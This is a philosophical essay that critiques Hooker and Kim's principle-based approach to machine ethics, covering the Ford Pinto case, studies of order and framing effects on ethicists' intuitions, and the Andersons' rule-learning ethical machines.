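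The function u gives the total net expected utility of an action under the given conditions. E(C(a), B(a)) means that alternative B is available, generalizable and respectful of autonomy, and → means "if … then". So the agent must be able to rationally believe that no available alternative that passes the other two tests would produce more utility than the chosen action. She does not fail the test just because things turn out badly.

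What people expect of one another can affect the result of the utilitarian test. Suppose a driver wants to pull out of a side street without waiting for a gap in the traffic. In some parts of the world, drivers on the main road expect this and make room. Elsewhere it could cause an accident, so waiting has greater expected utility.

Even if the derivation shows that everyone's happiness counts, it does not show that the agent should maximize the total. Kim and colleagues concede that one might instead maximize the utility of the worst-off person, in the spirit of John Rawls's difference principle, or combine total utility with some measure of equity. They use the sum because it simplifies the exposition and they think it is close enough for many practical purposes.

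### Putting the tests in order

Under the formula, no amount of utility can justify violating the generalization or autonomy principle. The philosopher Michael Smith (2025) also starts from agency in *The Ethics of Agency*. He derives two moral principles, one similar to a deontological principle and the other to a consequentialist one, but he holds that they need to be weighed against each other.

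The utilitarian test also helps to decide which plans the autonomy principle protects, so the order of the tests is less clear than it looks. For example, a woman might stay at home to watch a film although she knows she would do more good at a food bank. If her plan fails the utilitarian test, the autonomy principle does not protect it, and a neighbour who cuts off her television does not violate her autonomy as long as he prevents nothing else. His interference might well be wrong because it does more harm than good, but her freedom to watch the film would then depend on a calculation of utility, even though autonomy was supposed to come first.

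Kim and colleagues describe a case that the autonomy test can settle by itself. A pedestrian dashes in front of a fast-moving car while another car follows close behind. If the driver in front slams on the brakes, the second car may hit his, injuring the second driver. If he does not, he will hit the pedestrian. Kim and colleagues argue that braking is consistent with the second driver's plans, because a rear-end crash might not happen. Failing to brake is inconsistent with the pedestrian's plans, because the driver in front cannot rationally believe that she will escape death or serious injury. They conclude that he should brake, without applying the other tests, because braking is the only option that respects autonomy. This reasoning assumes that at least one option always passes all three tests, which their derivation does not guarantee.

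The verdict seems right, but the authors apply the standard unevenly. A safe stop is possible, however improbable, but the pedestrian might also leap clear. If bare possibility is enough, both options pass and the utilitarian test decides between them. If it is not, and a crash behind the car is very likely, both options may fail.

### The Ford Pinto

In Hooker's account of the Ford Pinto case, a utility calculation conflicts with autonomy. The Pinto was a small 1970s car whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire when another car hit it from behind. Hooker says Ford could have fixed the tank for $11 a car and avoided a projected 180 deaths, but declined because the cost of fixing 12.5 million cars exceeded the benefit, given a generally accepted value for a human life. AGSM, an Australian business school, puts the cost at $137.5 million and the benefit at about $49.5 million, counting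 $200,000 for each of 180 deaths, $67,000 for each of 180 serious burn injuries and $700 for each of 2,100 burned vehicles.

Hooker attributes Ford's decision not to recall the Pinto to its use of the utilitarian test alone, not to the managers' character. The managers knew that people would die without a recall, and the people riding in the cars had not agreed to that risk. Car buyers accept the known risks of an ordinary car, but not the risk of a defect they have not heard about. *Taking Ethics Seriously* describes Dennis Gioia, a Ford manager who supported the decision, drove a Pinto himself and later taught the case to business students. Gioia eventually changed his mind but gave no clear reasons, which Hooker takes as a sign that Gioia needed a better way of thinking about such decisions.

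On these figures, leaving the tank alone passes the utilitarian test but fails the autonomy test. It is therefore excluded from the comparison, and repairing the cars can pass the utilitarian test even though it comes out $88 million worse. But Ford might also have sold the cars unrepaired with a clear warning. If everyone at risk had given informed consent, this would have respected autonomy, and by Ford's figures it might have produced more utility than the repair. Hooker's principles could then have *required* Ford to leave the tank alone. Kim and colleagues leave open which standard to use, but the choice matters here because a Rawlsian standard would avoid this result by giving priority to the people who burned.

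Hooker's account of the calculation is mostly wrong. Ford prepared it in 1973 for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, to oppose a proposed safety rule. It dealt with fires after rollovers, not rear-end collisions. The 12.5 million vehicles were all manufacturers' US sales of cars and light trucks in one year, whereas Ford built only about 3.2 million Pintos in total. The 180 deaths were an annual estimate for all those vehicles, and Ford based its value for a life on the agency's figures.

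Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) popularized the claim that Ford had delayed safety improvements for eight years because a cost-benefit analysis showed they would not be profitable. The legal scholar Gary Schwartz challenged this account in "The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case" (1991). Nearly twenty years later, a writer for the trade publication WardsAuto still repeated it, then published a correction after a Ford manager pointed to Schwartz's article.

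*Polishing up the Pinto* (2005) reports some of the figures Schwartz collected. The Pinto had 7.0 fatal accidents with fire per million cars in operation each year, compared with 7.3 for small cars in general. Its overall death rate was 8.7 per cent below the average for subcompacts in 1975 and 4.7 per cent below in 1976. Its rate of fatal rear-end accidents with fire between 1975 and 1980 was higher, at 2.74 against 2.24 for other small cars, though Schwartz warned that this comparison was hard to interpret. The regulator did find the fuel system defective in 1978, and Ford recalled the cars.

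The case can still serve as a thought experiment, but the history weakens Hooker's verdict on the actual managers. He writes that they acknowledged that people would die if Ford didn't recall the Pinto, but the 1973 document contains no such admission. Ford's recall staff twice reviewed reports of Pinto fires and found no grounds for action. They may have been wrong, and with so many Pintos on the road it would have been hard to deny that the tank would kill someone. But any argument that the managers knew this has to rest on the crash tests and accident reports, not on the 1973 cost-benefit calculation.

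On these figures, a buyer who accepted the usual risks of a small car got one with a lower overall risk of death but a somewhat higher risk of one kind of fire. If she consented to a level of overall risk, Ford did not exceed it. Hooker must therefore hold that people consent to particular dangers, and he would need to say how specifically a manufacturer must describe them.

Even on Hooker's version of the facts, Ford fails the autonomy test only under a stricter standard than the one Kim and colleagues apply to braking. If fires killed people independently of one another and 180 deaths were expected, the chance of no deaths would be about one in 10⁷⁸. That outcome is still physically possible, and physical possibility was enough to permit the driver to brake. The autonomy test therefore needs a probability threshold, as the generalization test does, if it is to condemn Ford and permit the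 braking.

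## Can applied ethics do without moral intuition?

Hooker thinks that how a case strikes people is no basis for ethics. He therefore cannot argue for adding such a threshold to the autonomy test by saying that the verdicts on Ford and on the braking driver both seem right, though many people would.

### Ross, Rawls and Hooker's objections

The British philosopher W. D. Ross held that people have several basic duties, such as keeping promises and not harming others. These duties are "prima facie", meaning each is binding unless a stronger duty overrides it. No formula settles conflicts between duties, so people must judge case by case. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), Ross treated the moral convictions of thoughtful, educated people as evidence in ethics, just as sense perceptions are evidence in science.

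To reach reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls described in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), a person revises her moral principles and intuitions until they fit together. Suppose a doctor believes that one must always keep promises, but also that she may miss a lunch date to treat an accident victim. She can add an exception to the principle or change her mind about the lunch.

In *Taking Ethics Seriously*, Hooker calls this the dominant method for practical dilemmas and complains that it "cannot resolve fundamentally differing intuitions". Two people who start from opposite convictions may each reach an equilibrium and still disagree. Hooker and Kim allow that intuition may be an important part of ethical reasoning, but they object that an intuition is not an argument and that morally irrelevant cues can change it.

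Ross could agree that an intuition is not an argument. Neither is an observation, but science relies on observations, and every argument needs premises. Hooker's method also leaves some disagreements unresolved, because it can persuade only people who accept his principles. An advantage of his method is that people who agree on principles before a dispute have less chance to pick ones that favour their own side. The charge that intuitions are unreliable is more serious, because if it is true, Ross's comparison of intuition with sense perception fails.

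### Are ethicists' intuitions any better?

Someone who relies on intuition can grant that ordinary people's intuitions are unsteady and appeal instead to those of trained ethicists. In 2018 Hooker and Kim replied that professional intuitions are not significantly different, and cited a review by Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust. Hooker and Kim admitted in a footnote that the review covered whether ethicists behave as they say people should, not studies of their intuitions, but argued that it was still relevant if people often act on intuition. This is weak evidence, since an ethicist who thinks he should give more to charity but doesn't may still have good intuitions.

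By 2021, Kim and colleagues could cite direct tests. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, presented pairs of moral dilemmas in different orders to philosophers and two comparison groups. One pair came from the "trolley problem". In the Switch case, someone diverts a runaway vehicle from five people onto a track where it will kill one. In the Push case, someone stops the vehicle by pushing a person in front of it. Other pairs compared a drunk driver who hits a tree with one who hits a girl, and snatching a drowning person's life vest with failing to offer one's own.

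All the groups showed order effects of similar size. In *The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios* (Schwitzgebel 2011), one measure of the responses differed between the two orders by 19 percentage points among philosophers (54 against 73 per cent) and by 25 points among those with a doctorate in ethics (50 against 75). The order also affected whether philosophers afterwards endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect. In one order 62 per cent endorsed it, and in the other 46 per cent did.

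The same researchers then looked for conditions under which expertise would help. For *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants rated actions from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Across both groups, the average rating for diverting the vehicle, the Switch case, was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. The order affected philosophers no less than the others. Among philosophy professors who specialized in ethics, 26 per cent gave the two trolley cases the same rating when Switch came first, and 56 per cent did when it came second.

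The wording of the options mattered even more. In one scenario, a disease threatens to kill 800 people, and the choice is between saving 200 for certain and taking a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. A matching scenario involved a nuclear meltdown. In whichever of the two they saw first, 32 per cent of philosophers chose the gamble when the options described how many people would "be saved", and 79 per cent did when the options described how many would "die". The figures for the other academics were 43 and 83 per cent.

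Half the participants were told to consider other versions of each case and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took much longer, but the effects were just as large. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems, or said they already had stable opinions about them, did no better. The order of the trolley cases had earlier affected philosophers' views on double effect, but this time it made no detectable difference (59 against 62 per cent).

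Wiegmann, Horvath and Meyer (2020), in *Intuitive Expertise and Irrelevant Options*, tested the philosopher Peter Unger's claim that adding irrelevant options to the Push case would make pushing seem acceptable. The extra options raised ratings for pushing, and expert moral philosophers were no less susceptible than laypeople.

A later preregistered experiment was slightly more favorable to ethicists. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann (2021) tested five framing effects on moral philosophers and laypeople. In one scenario, a man could make a noise to draw a shark away from five swimmers, but the shark would then kill a fisherman. Laypeople's answers depended on whether the question mentioned the swimmers being saved or the fisherman being killed, but there was no detectable effect on philosophers' answers. Philosophers were still susceptible to the wording effect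 from the disease scenario. Across all five scenarios, framing affected philosophers somewhat less than laypeople, but the difference was not statistically significant. Horvath and Wiegmann acknowledged that correcting for the number of tests would make the laypeople's result in the shark case non-significant.

In one of the studies that Kim and colleagues cite, Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) reported that philosophers, like other people, judge an action differently depending on whether they imagine doing it themselves or watching someone else do it. In their own experiment, Horvath and Wiegmann found no such effect in either group, and they think it probably does not exist.

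These experiments are good evidence that ethicists' verdicts on difficult cases depend partly on order and wording, but they do not show that every moral conviction is unstable. The average rating for pushing someone to his death moved only from 5.5 to 5.2, and nobody tested whether philosophers' judgments about torturing children for fun are unstable. Some order effects may also involve reasoning. A person who has just condemned Push may notice that Switch also kills one person to save five, and judge it more harshly to be consistent. The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make their choices sensible. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect when the scenario came second, but it did not.

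A follower of Ross could therefore discard the unstable intuitions, as a scientist discards readings from a faulty instrument. But it is hard to know which intuitions are unstable, because the philosophers who thought their opinions were stable were as easily swayed as the rest. Horvath and Wiegmann conclude that nobody can tell by reflection alone where ethicists have an advantage. Finding out would take separate experiments on each bias.

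Relying on principles is not automatically safer. Philosophers in the 2015 study judged whether it is better or worse to harm someone in a personal, face-to-face way. Among those who had seen the Push case, 22 per cent said it was better, compared with 32 per cent of those who had seen a version with a trapdoor. Hooker can answer that he derives his principles rather than basing them on a survey. But people still have to judge whether the derivation works, and none of these experiments tested how consistently they do that.

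### The patient who refuses medication

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, have built machines based on Ross's model. *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015) describes a program that collects ethicists' judgments about which option is right in particular cases and how far each option satisfies or violates each duty. The program then searches for a general rule that fits all of these judgments. The Andersons used an early version of this approach in a small robot that reminded people to take medication.

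Hooker and Kim compare the two methods using one of the Andersons' cases. A doctor has prescribed a drug that will make a patient more comfortable if he takes it at a certain time. The machine reminds him, but he doesn't want to take it then. Should the machine notify a supervisor? The scores are as follows.

| Option | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify | 0 | 1 | −2 |
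| Don't notify | 0 | −1 | 2 |

The Andersons say the machine should not notify anyone, a verdict they take from the medical ethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock. The answer can change when more is at stake. In a scenario the Andersons wrote, a care robot accepts a patient's first postponement but fetches a nurse when further delay would soon leave him in pain.

Hooker and Kim deny that notifying the supervisor violates the patient's autonomy. He may prefer that the supervisor not find out, but a preference is not an action plan. He may plan not to tell the supervisor himself, but he can still carry out that plan if the machine does it. They looked for a justification of the opposite view in Buchanan and Brock's book and found only opinion. Since they assume that notifying produces more utility and passes the generalization test, their principles require the machine to notify.

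They then change the case so that a patient who refuses medication loses some privileges. Notification could now block his plan to use them. They propose that the machine notify the supervisor only if the patient has given informed consent and has not taken the drug on time. A patient who knows this rule can plan to use his privileges if he has taken the drug, or if he has not taken it but never consented. The machine would not notify the supervisor in either case, so there is no conflict. If it notified without consent, it would block the second plan.

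This is clear and easy to check, an advantage over a bare score of −2. But the disagreement about the original case is largely about what "autonomy" means. The Andersons count going against a patient's wishes as a violation of his autonomy, while Hooker and Kim count only interference with his plans. Hooker and Kim cannot show by definition that the patient has no complaint. A nurse who reads a patient's diary while he sleeps may not interfere with any of his plans, but most people would still say she wronged him. Hooker could explain the wrong in another way, for example as a broken promise of confidentiality. He could also say that the patient plans to keep the diary private, but the patient in the original case could equally plan to keep his refusal from the supervisor. The verdict would then depend on whether one describes secrecy as a plan or a preference.

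### Does one person need a score of −10,001?

Hooker and Kim also argue that scores cannot protect one person against many. They imagine a company that gets a manager sent to prison by testifying falsely against her, to satisfy the media and raise its share price. If 10,000 people each gain one unit of benefit, they say, the Andersons' system must score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001 to rule out the false testimony. If only one person gained, −2 would be enough. It makes no sense for the value of her autonomy to depend on how many people would profit from violating it.

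This would be a strong objection to a system that added up scores. In the medication case, addition would give the Andersons' verdict, since the scores for notifying sum to −1 and those for not notifying sum to 1. But their program works differently. It subtracts one option's scores from the other's, duty by duty, so that not notifying differs from notifying by (0, −2, 4). From many such comparisons it learns a rule of this form:

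p(a₁, a₂) ← (Δd₁ ≥ v₁,₁ ∧ … ∧ Δdₙ ≥ vₙ,₁) ∨ … ∨ (Δd₁ ≥ v₁,ₘ ∧ … ∧ Δdₙ ≥ vₙ,ₘ)

Here p(a₁, a₂) means that option a₁ is ethically preferable to a₂, each Δd is the difference on one duty, and each v is a minimum the program has learned. Option a₁ is preferable if the differences meet all the minimums in at least one bracketed clause. If one clause required only a better score on autonomy, the company would have to spare the manager no matter how many shareholders stood to gain.

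The rule that Hooker and Kim quote has thresholds too. Under it, a health worker should challenge a patient's decision if the decision is not fully autonomous and involves either any violation of the duty to avoid harm or a severe violation of the duty to do good. The rule never requires her to challenge a fully autonomous decision, whatever the benefit. In the interview *Towards Moral Machines*, Anderson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) explain that the system learned this rule for a different dilemma, in which a patient refuses a recommended treatment and the worker must decide whether to try again to change his mind.

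Thresholds can also produce contradictory rankings. The program was given six cases about when a car should take over from its driver, and it learned that an option is preferable if it does better either at staying in lane or at preventing imminent harm to people. If the car can avoid a pedestrian only by leaving its lane, this rule makes each option preferable to the other, since staying does better at keeping the lane and swerving does better at preventing harm. The Andersons say that more cases would refine the rule. They may be right, but only because ethicists would supply the correct answers. Hooker and Kim could fairly say the same about the manager, since the system would protect her only if ethicists supplied that answer, and it could not provide a reason why they were right.

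### Expertise and consensus

The Andersons do not think machines should copy ordinary moral opinion, which Michael Anderson describes as full of partiality and inconsistency. They argue that ethics has experts, as other disciplines do, and that people who have spent a career studying it are likely to understand it better. Their program also checks for contradictions. If an ethicist gives different verdicts on two cases with identical scores, she must correct a verdict or find a difference between the cases. This would catch careless answers but miss a bias that affected her answers consistently.

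To test the learned rules, the Andersons asked five ethicists 28 questions each, and 123 of the 140 answers (88 per cent) matched the system's. One of the five worked on the project and agreed with the system every time; without that person's answers, the figure is 85 per cent. On every question, most of the ethicists agreed with the system, although 60 per cent of the questions came from cases it had learned from. The ethicists disagreed most on questions about refused treatment, the dilemma behind the rule that Hooker and Kim quote.

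Such agreement is useful to an engineer, but it is limited evidence of truth. In the 2015 experiment, a large majority of philosophers chose the gamble under one wording, and a large majority rejected it under the other. A panel of ethicists could therefore reach a consensus either way, depending on how the question was worded.

The Andersons would not let machines decide matters on which ethicists disagree. Hooker and Kim answer that a machine may have to act anyway, since not choosing is also a choice. For example, a robot that sets aside a disputed question about notifying the supervisor has in effect not notified them. By 2021 Susan Anderson had made an exception for driverless cars, because she expected them to save lives and thought people might accept them sooner if a majority of the public chose how they should behave in fatal situations. Hooker and Kim argue that because people build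 driverless cars to avoid human error, it would be inconsistent to rely on human intuition in programming them. But the errors Susan Anderson has in mind come from drivers who are distracted, tired or impaired, and an ethicist using intuition need not be in any of these states.

### From "is" to "ought"

In 2021 Kim and colleagues added an argument that would apply even if intuitions were steady. No valid argument leads from purely factual premises to a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. The fact that many people find deception unethical does not imply that it is unethical. One could add the premise that machines ought to have human values, but that premise would also need a justification. Learning values from behaviour can also go wrong in practice, as when Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from Twitter users and began to repeat their racist remarks. Selecting the training data carefully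 would not solve the problem, because designers need ethical principles to select it, and learning those principles from the same data would be circular.

For this reason, they have ethical theory supply the test propositions and observation check them. People's values still matter as facts. For instance, if the public expects machines to behave differently from humans, machines may be subject to different implied promises, which could change whether an action generalizes.

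The argument works against anyone who infers right and wrong from a survey, but it is less effective against Ross. His evidence is that breaking a promise is wrong, not that educated people think so, just as a scientist's evidence is that the needle points to five, not that someone reported it. Because Ross's premise is already normative, he does not infer an "ought" from an "is", though one can still doubt that the premise is true or that anyone knows it.

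Hooker also needs a normative premise, and he gets it from rationality, since his tests depend on what an agent can believe without being irrational. A survey of shop owners can show how they would respond to widespread theft, but not how much evidence makes a belief rational. Hooker and Kim say that their approach calls on human judgment "only in matters of fact", but programmers would also have to judge what is rational to believe and when one action "interferes" with another.

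### Does Hooker rely on intuition after all?

Hooker assumes that reason is universal and admits that he may not know this. A critic could call the assumption an intuition, but it is not obviously a *moral* one, because it concerns what counts as a reason in any subject. Hooker rules out only moral intuitions. The objection has more force against his stronger claim that anyone who chooses for herself chooses for everyone, because people who find this natural may already be thinking of morality as a set of common rules.

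Hooker's treatment of cases also suggests that he may rely on intuition himself. The simple autonomy principle failed to forbid throwing a bomb into a crowd, so he extended it to groups. Reflective equilibrium also changes principles that give the wrong answer. Hooker can reply that the bomb case only revealed a gap, and that the separate argument from compatible rules justifies the extension. That reply depends on the argument, which does not show which of two conflicting plans must give way.

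Hooker also takes care to show that the lie protecting Anne Frank passes the generalization test. He may only be answering critics who say that it fails, which he can do without treating their intuition as evidence. We would learn more from seeing whether he kept to his principles when he found a verdict unacceptable, as he asks others to do. Parfit's German civilian, whose lie saves people only because the police trust civilians, seems to fail the test. She plainly did not act wrongly, but Hooker could not use that as evidence against the principle. He would have to find a flaw in it on other grounds or say that she acted wrongly.
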